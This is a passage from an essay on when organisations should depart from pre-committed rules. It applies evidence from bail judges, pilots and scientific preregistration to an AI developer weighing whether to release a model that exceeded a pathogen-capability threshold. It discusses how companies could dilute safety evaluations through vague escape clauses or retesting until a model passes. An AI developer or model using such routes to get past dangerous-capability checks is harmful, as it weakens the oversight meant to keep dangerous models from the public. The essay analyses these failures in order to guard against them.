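A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant or detain them before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, an algorithm used facts such as age and prior arrests to produce risk scores and recommend release or detention. The judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

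By law, these judges may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. That gives researchers a clear measure of success, but only for released defendants, since someone in jail cannot skip court. For the same reason, a judge who detains someone unnecessarily never learns of the mistake.

The researchers got around this with the help of the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone below a given risk score. From the trend across judges, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if all the defendants below that score had gone free. They could then compare each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants:

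difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The difference is zero for a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order. A positive difference means the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody. The 69% figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points, but the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm held under many changes of method. It also held when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, in case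 the judges cared mainly about serious crime.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, so luck doesn't explain the gap. Years of experience did not predict success, and former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

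The weaker judges also reacted to things that only resembled broken legs. One was hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which revealed almost nothing about the next defendant. After such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a graph in the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the research bureau that circulated the study. The better judges showed no such drop.

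### Pilots and unstable approaches

Airlines require an aircraft to meet certain criteria by a set height when landing, such as limits on speed and rate of descent. If it does not, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 96% of approaches are stable, and crews go around in only about 3% of the others. In 10,000 approaches, about 400 are unstable, and crews continue about 388 of them in breach of their own airline's policy.

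Nobody has reviewed these decisions one by one, as pharmacists did with the prescriptions. Much of the evidence comes from accidents. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) cites a study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. The study found that going around would have prevented 83% of them. This sample contains only flights that went wrong, but almost all unstable approaches that crews continue end in a safe landing.

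The same report allows an estimate of the risk the crews accept. Just over half of the excursions on landing followed a fully stable approach, so slightly less than half followed the small minority of approaches that were unstable. If 4% of approaches were unstable throughout those years, an unstable approach was roughly twenty times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. Some of that difference may come from bad weather or difficult airports, which can both make an approach unstable and make the landing dangerous. Still, continuing an unstable approach can be a mistake even when the pilot is right to expect a safe landing.

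Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, and aircraft are more likely to go out of control during a go-around than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing would be riskier, and they concede that the Foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low. Pilots in the project also said the criteria were unrealistic, so poor rules explain some of the overrides. But Blajev and Curtis also found that pilots underestimated the danger, and that managers paid little attention to breaches and had come to accept them as normal.

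### Why the rates differ

Doctors' overrides prove right more often than judges' do, but the quality of the rules explains this better than doctors' skill at making exceptions does. Many drug alerts ignore facts that are already in the patient's record, so doctors have many real exceptions to find. The hiring test and the bail algorithm were built from data on how earlier workers and defendants had turned out, so they left fewer exceptions. Doctors do much worse when they override better rules. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others on guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors chose no better than at random.

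Part of the gap may also come from how researchers measured success. Reviewers can approve an override because the reason is respectable, even if that sort of reason seldom leads to better results. The hiring and bail studies measured only results. If reviewers had assessed the judges' reasons, as the pharmacists did, they would probably have found many of the overrides sensible.

Private information helps only if it predicts the outcome. The best judges had information that did, and doctors may too when they are the patients. Angelova and colleagues mention a finding by Finkelstein and others that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. The managers in the hiring study also had private information, from interviews and résumés, but many of them would have done better to ignore it.

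People also need feedback to learn which of their hunches to trust. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the workers they had chosen, and the judges never learned what the people they detained would have done if released. Pilots learn the outcome of an unstable approach within minutes, but it is nearly always a safe landing. A crew that has landed safely after fifty such approaches may conclude that the criteria are too strict, much as NASA took comfort from earlier flights with damaged seals before it launched Challenger.

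Finally, the person deciding may have a stake in the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The economist Albright studied a court system where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apparently because a judge who followed it would take less of the blame if things went wrong. In both studies, judges seem to have followed or ignored the algorithm partly for reasons unrelated to the defendant. Unlike a judge whose worry about blame is a reason to follow a recommendation to detain, a developer with a launch date has a reason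 to depart from its threshold.

### What carries over to an AI developer

The developer's threshold is more like a drug alert than like the bail algorithm. The developer had no record of attacks to show what score on the pathogen questions signals danger, so it had to rely on expert judgment. Rules made this way are often wrong, which gives the staff's objection some initial credibility.

A broken leg is a good reason to predict that the man will stay at home. The staff have found only a reason to distrust the score, because a textbook answers most of the questions. Without the score, they don't know whether the model is dangerous, so they need separate evidence that it is safe. Their claim that it helps very little with laboratory work would count only if they had tested it properly. If the questions are poor, they were also poor for every earlier model that passed. When doctors are nearly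 always right to override an alert, Poly and colleagues recommend revising the alert. The equivalent here would be a better test for all models, including those that scored below the threshold.

The developer also overrides too rarely to learn how good its overrides are. The judges in the bail study heard about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers still considered their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. A company that sets aside a threshold once or twice a year could not learn in any useful time whether it belongs with the 10% or the 90%. It also could not tell from its staff's experience, because experience did not distinguish the better judges from the rest.

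The head of testing therefore cannot use a figure from any of these fields the way the pilot Aisha could use her 50%. Overrides did best where the rule was crude and the person had a checkable fact about the particular case. She has a crude rule but not yet such a fact. She also has a large stake in the answer and almost no feedback, so she should start out more doubtful about overriding the rule than a doctor is about dismissing an allergy alert for a patient who has taken the drug for years.

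Feedback will be slow and mostly uninformative. A doctor can watch a patient for a reaction and stop the drug, but the developer cannot safely let people try to build a weapon with its model to find out whether it helps. If it releases the model, a plot may take years to come to light. If it holds the model back, nobody sees what would have happened, just as nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The bail study made up for these missing outcomes by using the near-random assignment of judges, but nobody randomly assigns AI models to be released or held back. Without that assignment, the bail data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

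A record of harmless releases would not help much either. Suppose each override carried a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, which almost anyone would consider far too high. A developer that made ten such releases would still have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of avoiding a catastrophe, even though every decision to release was badly wrong.

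## First test: reasons stated in advance

If observers cannot tell from a release's outcome in time whether an override was right, they have to judge the override by the reasons the company gives. That is easier when the company has already said which reasons it would accept. The developer could have stated those reasons in 2024, when it had no launch to protect and did not know how its later models would score.

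### Writing the list and sorting the reasons

When the company sets its threshold, it also writes down what evidence would justify dropping it. For the pathogen questions, this might be a trial in which novices with access to the model do no better at laboratory work than novices without it. The company also lists reasons that would not justify dropping the threshold, such as a rival's release, what the company would lose by waiting, or a missed deadline. It then names someone to compare any later reasons with what it wrote, preferably a person who won't be involved in proposing an override.

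When a team does propose one, this person splits the team's case into separate reasons and sorts them. A reason the company listed in advance counts if the evidence fits the description. A reason the company excluded in advance does not count, however persuasive it has become. Any other reason is unforeseen and needs separate treatment, because the company never decided what to do about it.

The excluded reasons may matter a great deal, since delay costs money and users lose something while they wait. But the company knew in 2024 that it would face deadlines and rivals, and it made the commitment anyway, so it learns nothing new when they arrive. Sun similarly advised against reconsidering a resolution because of the circumstances it was meant to withstand.

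A rival's release is the hardest of these reasons to exclude, because a second model may add little risk if everyone can already use an equally dangerous one. A company that wants to count this as a reason should list it in 2024 and say how it would establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, rather than raise it for the first time in the week the rival launches.

A list of reasons written in advance can show only that nobody made up the standard to suit the occasion. It can't show whether a reason is true, because a listed reason may rest on a bad experiment and the list may omit a correct one.

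### Fixing the standard before seeing the candidate

People do make up standards in this way, often without realising it. In *Constructed Criteria*, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked participants to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise but had little formal education, while the other was well educated but had little street experience. The researchers varied which one was the man. Participants tended to favour him in either case. They judged accurately what each applicant had to offer, but treated a qualification as more important to the job when the man had it. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, participants shifted the criteria in favour of the woman.

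In a further experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen had some participants commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria had helped cause the discrimination and were not just an explanation given afterwards.

Someone who chose the educated man could have sincerely said that a police chief needs an education. That answer would not have revealed a bias, which became visible only when the researchers compared many people who had seen different pairings. The same problem arises when the developer's staff say that laboratory skill matters more than book knowledge. Their view is reasonable, but nobody can tell whether they would have held it if the model had been weak on book knowledge and strong in the laboratory.

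The experiment supports writing the criteria early, but the developer's situation differs from it in two ways. Participants who committed to criteria in advance did not know whom those criteria would help, whereas the people who wrote the 2024 policy knew it would apply to their own company's models. The participants also learned nothing in the meantime that might have shown their criteria were mistaken, while the developer's staff had two years of test results.

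Scientists have more experience of this second difficulty, and many now preregister their studies by posting a dated plan of the hypotheses, methods and analyses, ideally before collecting any data. One justification for this draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. As Rubin (2025) explains in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed, or done worse, had it been false. A man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole has not passed such a test, even if he is an excellent shot. The staff's review of the pathogen questions was severe only if it would probably have upheld the threshold had the threshold been right, which by definition is not true of a compromised judgment.

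There is some evidence that fixing the standard in advance changes what scientists report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of heart treatments funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. The sample is small and other things about the trials changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The amount of detail in the plan also seems to matter. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found that in economics experiments, preregistration alone made little difference to signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result), but studies with a full analysis plan showed fewer signs.

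### How often scientists depart from the plan without saying so

A plan can expose a change of standard only if someone compares it with what happened. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Comparing dream to reality* for articles in *Psychological Science* that earned a preregistration badge between 2015 and 2017. Of the 27 studies they could assess, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose, and nine of these studies disclosed none of their departures.

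Some departures in the sample were trivial. One team recruited 81 children instead of 80 and disclosed the mistake. But the undisclosed changes most often involved the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding participants, both of which can change a result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*, the journal has since dropped the badge and requires authors to state their departures.

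Clinical trials have a similar problem with the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled results from 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that between 29% and 37% had at least one discrepancy between the registered primary outcome and the published one. These figures include changes that researchers disclosed, because many of the underlying articles did not record disclosure. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found discrepancies in 45 of 102 comparisons in early COVID-19 research, and the researchers had not justified any of the discrepancies.

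Many of these scientists departed from their plans without saying so, even though they had posted the plans publicly. Few had as much money at stake as a company before a launch. So the developer needs someone whose job is to make the comparison, and it should not expect a busy reader to do it unprompted. In one trial mentioned in the 2023 review, medical journals sent their peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies. A later feasibility study came closer to what the developer needs by giving one reviewer the specific task of checking for discrepancies.

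### When a departure makes the test better

Departing from a plan is sometimes right, and *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) lists five occasions for it: an unforeseen event, an error in the plan, missing information, the violation of an untested assumption, and the discovery that an auxiliary hypothesis is false. An auxiliary hypothesis is a background belief that connects a test to what it is meant to measure. The developer's threshold depends on the auxiliary hypothesis that a model with a high score on the pathogen questions could help a novice make a weapon. The staff say this hypothesis is false, so their reason is of a kind that Lakens recognises.

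Lakens asks how a departure from the plan affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. A departure can increase one while reducing the other. Suppose a researcher's planned analysis finds no effect. She then notices a few very unusual measurements, removes them and finds an effect. Her new analysis may be more valid, because the unusual measurements may have been errors. But it is a less severe test, because she might not have looked for problems if the first result had pleased her.

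Lakens suggests judging how much a departure has reduced a test's severity by checking whether other analyses the researcher could plausibly have defended lead to the same conclusion. For the developer, this means trying several reasonable repairs to the pathogen test. It could remove the questions that a textbook answers and set a new pass mark for the rest, ask outside biologists to write harder questions, or run a laboratory trial. The choice of repair matters little if the model looks safe on all of these, but it largely determines the result if the model looks safe only on the one the staff picked.

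A departure can also make a test more severe. The staff would do this if they replaced the questions with a laboratory trial that a dangerous model would be more likely to fail. But they propose only to discard the questions, which would make the test less severe.

Rubin thinks Lakens's approach overlooks a problem. Each extra analysis gives a false claim another chance to pass. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests, each with a probability α of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − α)*ᵏ*. With three tests at 5% each, it is about 14%. A researcher who allows herself to depart from the plan whenever the data seem to call for it does not know how many tests she would have run on other data, so she cannot calculate her error rate, even if she acts in good faith. Rubin concludes that a preregistration that permits such departures makes severity no easier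 to evaluate than having no preregistration.

This objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how often a developer would let a dangerous model through, because a developer that may replace any failed test with one it considers more valid cannot give that number. But an outsider can still use the list to see which reasons the company had accepted before it saw the score and which it produced afterwards. Without the list, the outsider would have to take the company's word for that.

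Rubin also argues that in Karl Popper's philosophy of science, it matters little when a researcher thought of an argument. Popper accepted that scientists are biased in favour of their own theories, and relied on other scientists to attack those theories on their merits. On that view, the textbook argument should be judged by its content, regardless of who thought of it or when. This is right when critics can examine the evidence. But a developer has good reason to keep its pathogen questions secret, and outsiders cannot study a model it has not released, so the date of an argument is one of the few things they can check.

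### How a list fails

A vague list can fail without anyone noticing. Claesen and colleagues excluded seven of the original 38 plans because they lacked basic details, such as a planned sample size or statistical analysis. When a remaining plan was too vague to tell whether the researchers had departed from it, Claesen and colleagues recorded no departure. An author could look more faithful to a plan by writing a vaguer one. A policy that allowed an override if the model gave "no significant assistance" would have the same weakness. Two years later, the staff could decide that step-by-step advice is not significant because an expert would not need it, and say that the phrase had always meant this.

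*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024) examined 300 studies and found that their plans often left out methodological details, but that researchers who used more comprehensive templates usually wrote plans that were easier for others to carry out. A company can also use a template, one that requires it to state, for every condition on its list, what it will measure, on whom and by what date, and what result would meet the condition. It can then ask two people who did not help draft the condition to apply it to some invented cases. If they disagree, the wording is still too vague.

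A list may also be precise but far too long. Suppose a policy names twenty conditions, any one of which would allow an override, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to hold when the model is dangerous. If the conditions are independent, the chance that at least one appears to hold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though each might look strict on its own. The company can avoid this by keeping the list short, or by requiring several conditions to hold together.

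The company could also wait until a launch approaches to revise the list. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early description of such policies by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asks developers not to change a policy in a rushed or opaque way. It would help to apply amendments only to models that the company has not yet tested. The staff could then correct the threshold for the next model without clearing the one that prompted the correction.

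The hardest failure to prevent is not foreseeing a good reason. The people who wrote the 2024 policy could not list every discovery that might later matter, and a rule that barred all unlisted reasons would make the company act on beliefs it knew to be false. Sometimes a late reason is plainly a good one. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo uses the solar eclipse of 1919 to show that a hypothesis found in the data can still pass a severe test. Astronomers photographed stars near the sun to see whether gravity bent their light as much as Einstein had predicted. One set of photographs favoured a much smaller, Newtonian figure. The astronomers set these aside because, they said, the sun's heat had distorted a mirror, which was a convenient conclusion for anybody who hoped that Einstein was right. But the distortion had also affected the focus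 of the star images, so others could check the explanation without assuming that Einstein's theory was true.

An unforeseen reason should therefore remain admissible, but it should face a higher bar than a listed one and go to an outside reviewer. A team looking for a late argument has endless possible reasons to search and will report whichever seems to hold, so finding one is much weaker evidence than finding that a condition stated in 2024 has come true. The team also needs a check that could have counted against its argument, as the astronomers had in the blurred images. For example, the developer could give a textbook to people without biological training and see how many of the pathogen questions they answer. If they do badly, the staff's argument is much weaker.

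The higher bar applies only to reasons for departing from the commitment. If somebody finds an unforeseen reason to think the model is more dangerous than its score suggests, the company can act on it at once, since launch pressure is unlikely to have produced it.

### One threshold, two escape clauses

Suppose that the 2024 policy had included an escape clause for the pathogen threshold. A hurried drafter might have written this:

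> The company may release a model above the threshold if new evidence or changed circumstances indicate that doing so would not significantly increase overall risk.

A more careful drafter might have written this instead:

> The company may release a model above the threshold without the added safeguards only if a trial shows that it gives novices little help with laboratory work. In the trial, one group of novices will use the model with its refusals switched off, and another will use only the internet. The first group's completion rate on a fixed set of harmless practice tasks must be no more than 10 percentage points higher than the second's, even at the top of the trial's margin of error. The company will publish the trial plan before the trial begins. Rivals' releases, the cost of delay and missed dates do not count as reasons for release. The company must send any other reason to outside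 reviewers, and the threshold stays in force until they answer. The head of internal audit will compare the company's reasons with this clause and report to the board.

The sentence about the margin of error is there because a tiny trial can easily fail to find a difference. Without it, the company could meet the condition by testing six people.

Five weeks before the launch, the staff send the board a memo giving four reasons to release the model on time. The two clauses treat these reasons very differently.

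| Reason in the memo | Under the loose clause | Under the careful clause |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook answers most of the questions | Counts as new evidence | Unforeseen: goes to outside reviewers |
| Two staff biologists tried the model for an afternoon and found it little help in the laboratory | Counts as new evidence | Listed, but the company has not run the trial |
| A rival released a similar model last month | Counts as a changed circumstance | Excluded |
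| A delay would cost the company a large contract | Counts, if the staff argue that a poorer company can afford less safety research | Excluded |

Under the loose clause, the company launches on schedule and can truthfully say that it followed its policy. That would be true even if the biologists were wrong. Under the careful clause, two of the reasons don't count, the textbook argument goes to reviewers, and the biologists' impression becomes a prediction for the company to test. Meanwhile, the company can either wait for the trial or put the safeguards in place.

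If the trial takes three months and finds that the model is little help, the careful clause will have held the company back needlessly for most of that time. The clause may also be mistaken, because harmless practice tasks may be a poor guide to how people make weapons. But a critic can point to the task or number that is wrong, whereas nobody could say what would make the loose clause forbid a release.

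### The clause that required an admission

METR's 2023 description contained an unusual escape clause, meant for a situation in which cautious developers stop while careless ones carry on. A developer could write into its policy that in some scenarios it may continue scaling (making its models more capable) if it believes the risks from other developers' scaling are unacceptably high. It must first have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and must keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included.

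The clause thus accepts competition as a reason, although a careful list would normally exclude it. A developer that invokes the clause must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its "scaling is no longer safe". It must make clear that AI systems, including its own, already pose catastrophic risks, not just hypothetical future ones. It must also keep testing for dangerous capabilities.

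This requirement separates two claims that a company under pressure could easily confuse: that the model is safe, so the commitment does not apply, and that the model is not safe, but stopping alone would make matters worse. The staff's memo mixes the two by citing the rival's release alongside the textbook argument. Under METR's clause, the company could rely on the rival's release only if it gave up the claim that its own model is safe. Few companies would admit this to a regulator merely to meet a launch date, so the admission gives outsiders some reason to believe that the company is sincere.

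The developer must still judge what much of the wording means. METR does not say which scenarios qualify, how high a risk is unacceptable, or how much lobbying a developer must do before it has exhausted the alternatives. The clause requires the developer to inform employees, directors and officials, but not the public.

A company that does not want to call its work unsafe can also avoid the clause by finding that its model never reached the threshold. This may put more pressure on the head of testing when she interprets the pathogen score, since an unfavorable reading would force her company to either stop or make a damaging admission. An escape clause like this needs an equally strict rule about who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and on what evidence.

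METR's clause also works poorly when the evidence is unclear, a problem that came up in the dispute over Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy. A developer that merely cannot rule out danger, like those that added safeguards in 2025, cannot honestly say either that its model is safe or that it poses an immediate catastrophic risk, so the clause leaves it with no accurate statement to make. A better version would let the developer report that it cannot show the model to be safe and intends to proceed anyway, and would require it to publish the test results behind that statement.

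## Second test: how strong the new evidence must be

Published test results help outsiders only if they can tell how much the results prove. A company may write down its conditions years in advance and still accept weak evidence that one of them holds. So it also needs an evidence threshold, which sets how strong the evidence must be before the company may depart from the commitment.

A finding of "safe" is evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the model were unsafe. Silence from a working smoke alarm is reassuring because a fire would probably have set it off, but an alarm with a flat battery stays silent whether or not there is a fire. Statisticians measure this difference with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Silence from the dead alarm has a ratio of 1, so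 it gives the owner no reason to change their mind about whether there is a fire. A fully compromised judgment also has a ratio of 1, because it would have come out the same whatever the evidence.

### What a finding of "safe" is worth

Suppose 30% of the models that score above the pathogen threshold are unsafe to release without the added safeguards. The other 70% are safe, because the company set the threshold with a margin. Staff under pressure to launch call 95% of the safe models safe. They also call 60% of the unsafe models safe, because they can usually find something wrong with the test. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.

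Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are unsafe and the staff clear 180 of them. They also clear 665 of the 700 safe ones. So of the 845 models they clear, 180 are unsafe, or about 21%. In general, if *u* is the chance that the model is unsafe before anyone reviews it, *f* is the rate at which reviewers clear unsafe models, and *t* is the rate at which they clear safe ones, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of being unsafe after a finding of "safe" = *uf* / (*uf* + (1 − *u*)*t*)

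Now suppose the company instead asks outside reviewers, who clear 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. They would clear 630 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, so a model they clear has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe. If the staff and the reviewers both clear a model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 2.9%.

| Who calls the model safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it is unsafe |
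|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | none | 30% |
| The staff | 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 | 21% |
| The outside reviewers | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 4.5% |
| Both, if independent | 1.6 × 9 ≈ 14 | 2.9% |

The reviewers' finding is much stronger evidence than the staff's, even though the reviewers are more likely to hold back a safe model by mistake. If they never made that mistake, the 4.5% chance that a model they cleared is unsafe would fall only to 4.1%. If they instead cleared half as many unsafe models, it would fall to 2.3%.

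A staff recommendation against a launch would be stronger evidence than one in favor. The staff call 40% of unsafe models unsafe but only 5% of safe ones, so if they recommended against a launch, the chance that the model was unsafe would rise from 30% to 77%.

The 2.9% also assumes that the two groups make their mistakes independently. They won't if the reviewers rely on the staff's experiments or read the staff's memo before forming a view. In the worst case, the reviewers miss only dangers the staff also miss, and the chance stays between 4.5% and 5%, as if the staff had said nothing. For the same reason, ten employees with the same launch date do not provide ten independent findings, which matters when a company surveys its own staff, as Anthropic did about Claude Opus 4.6.

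### How the cost of a mistake sets the bar

Whether 2.9% is low enough depends on what happens if the company is wrong. Suppose a mistaken override does 50 times as much harm as needless restraint, which we count as 1. If the chance that the model is unsafe is *p*, the expected harm is 50*p* from releasing it and 1 − *p* from holding it back. Releasing is better only if *p* is below 1/51, which is slightly under 2%. On the staff's word alone, the expected harm is about 10.7 from releasing and 0.8 from waiting. With the reviewers' agreement, the gap narrows to about 1.5 versus 1.0, but waiting is still better.

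The same reasoning gives the strength of evidence that the company needs. If *C* is the cost ratio:

required likelihood ratio = *C* × *u* / (1 − *u*) = 50 × 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 21

The staff's finding has a ratio of 1.6 and the reviewers' has a ratio of 9, for a combined ratio of 14. One more independent finding with a ratio of about 1.5 would raise the combined ratio to the required level.

The bar moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

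| Assumption | Required ratio | Whose findings are enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 30% initially unsafe, cost ratio 50 | 21 | Not even both together |
| 10% initially unsafe | 5.6 | The reviewers alone |
| 50% initially unsafe | 50 | Not even both together |
| Cost ratio 10 | 4.3 | The reviewers alone |
| Cost ratio 25 | 11 | Both together |
| Cost ratio 500 | 214 | Not even both together |

For comparison, a cost ratio of 10 matches the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A ratio of 50 doesn't seem too high for help with a biological weapon.

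The staff's finding is not enough to justify a release in any of these rows. With a cost ratio of 50, it would be enough only if the initial chance that the model was unsafe was about 3% or less. If that chance was below 2%, the company could release the model without asking anyone. So the staff's finding can change the decision in favor of release only if the initial chance was between 2% and 3%.

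The company can also lower the bar by adding partial safeguards. If filters and access limits halved the damage an unsafe model could do, the cost ratio would fall to 25, and the two findings together would justify a release. Adding such safeguards, as several companies did in 2025, may be much quicker than proving the model safe. The loss from holding back also grows with the length of the delay, so a company that compares releasing now with never releasing will set its bar too low. It should compare releasing now with waiting until it can get a better answer.

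### Testing until something passes

Passing a test that only 10% of unsafe models pass is fairly strong evidence of safety, but that evidence weakens quickly if the developer may try again after each failure. An unsafe model with a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests has about a 41% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵). A safe model with a 90% chance on each is almost certain to pass at least one. If a company may run five tests and reports only that its model "passed", the likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.4, compared with 9 for a single test. If the chance that the model is unsafe was 30% before the report, it falls only to 15%.

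A reader who saw all five results might conclude the opposite. One pass and four failures are 729 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, and would raise the chance that the model is unsafe from 30% to over 99%. So whether the pass looks reassuring depends on whether the company mentions the failures.

Real tests are seldom independent. Five versions of the pathogen test would probably have a lot in common, so a model that failed one would tend to fail the others. An unsafe model's chance of passing at least one would therefore be between 10% and 41%. The developer may also have a good reason to test again. The software may have crashed halfway through, or the developer may have added a filter, in which case the second test is of a different product. But a developer that looks for crashes only after the model fails gives itself extra chances to pass.

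Medical researchers have a similar problem when they look at the results of a clinical trial before it ends. They have good reason to look, because they don't want to go on giving patients the worse treatment. But suppose the two treatments are equally good, and the researchers look five times at equal intervals, each time applying the usual standard that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. Their chance of announcing a difference at some point is then about 14%. (Five separate trials would give 23%. The figure is lower here because each look includes the patients from the looks before it.)

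In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution that many trials now use. The researchers decide in advance how many times they will look at the data. Each time, they calculate *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would typically shift it. They stop early only if *z* reaches a boundary, which starts very high and falls as data accumulate. With *K* planned looks, the boundary at look *k* is *c* × √(*K*/*k*), where *c* keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial at 5%. For five looks, *c* is about 2.04.

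| Look | Boundary for *z* | Equivalent *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

A trial with only one look would need a *z* of 1.96, so looking early raises the final threshold only slightly, but researchers can stop at the first look only if the result is overwhelming. Later methods let researchers look at times they did not plan, but every look uses up part of the 5%, and they can't increase the total. Many trials also use a lower boundary for stopping because of harm.

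The developer could do something similar by deciding before the first test how many attempts it will allow, and counting all of them. To keep an unsafe model's chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts at 10%, it would have to make each test hard enough that the model has only about a 2% chance of passing. The developer should still be free to stop at the first sign of danger.

### Why people check bad news twice

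Accepting a model's good test results but looking harder at its bad ones has much the same effect as deliberately testing it until it passes, and teams are more likely to do it. The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied this habit in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one experiment, which Decision Science News recounts, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him. Those who liked him kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

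In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez had people put saliva on a strip of paper that would supposedly reveal an enzyme deficiency. They told some people that a change of colour meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People waited longer before accepting this result when it meant they had the deficiency.

According to Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about a claim they dislike. Almost any claim has some evidence for it and almost any study has some flaw, so people can usually get the answer they want to either question.

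Their experiment used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and the task is to turn over only the cards that can test it. The answer is E and 7, because only those two could break the rule. Only about 20% of people solve the puzzle, and many choose the 4 and overlook the 7.

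Dawson and her colleagues first used a questionnaire to class 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then tested a claim that everyone of one type in a study had died early. The four cards stood for people in that study, with their type on one side and an early or late death on the other, and the student had to pick two. Of the students whose own type was said to die early, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. The sample was small, but a second study that used a threatening stereotype gave a similar result.

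The researchers had assigned the claims at random, so the threatened students were presumably no cleverer than the rest. They wanted the rule to be false, which led them to the card that could disprove it. Simply wanting the right answer seems to help much less. Dawson and colleagues note that paying people for correct answers has little effect, and that telling them to look for counterexamples usually helps only modestly. A developer is therefore unlikely to gain much by urging its staff to be careful. It would probably do better to give their safety argument to someone who would enjoy finding a flaw in it.

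Checking unwelcome evidence more closely can be reasonable. A nurse whose thermometer reads 45°C for a cheerful patient should take the temperature again, because everything else she knows counts against the reading. The developer's staff might give the same reason for rechecking a surprisingly high score. But that reason applies equally to welcome surprises, so a team that relies on it should be just as ready to repeat a test when a model does surprisingly well on safety.

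### Would the same evidence have counted the other way?

The company can therefore check each piece of evidence by asking whether it would have accepted the same kind of evidence, gathered in the same way, if the result had pointed in the other direction.

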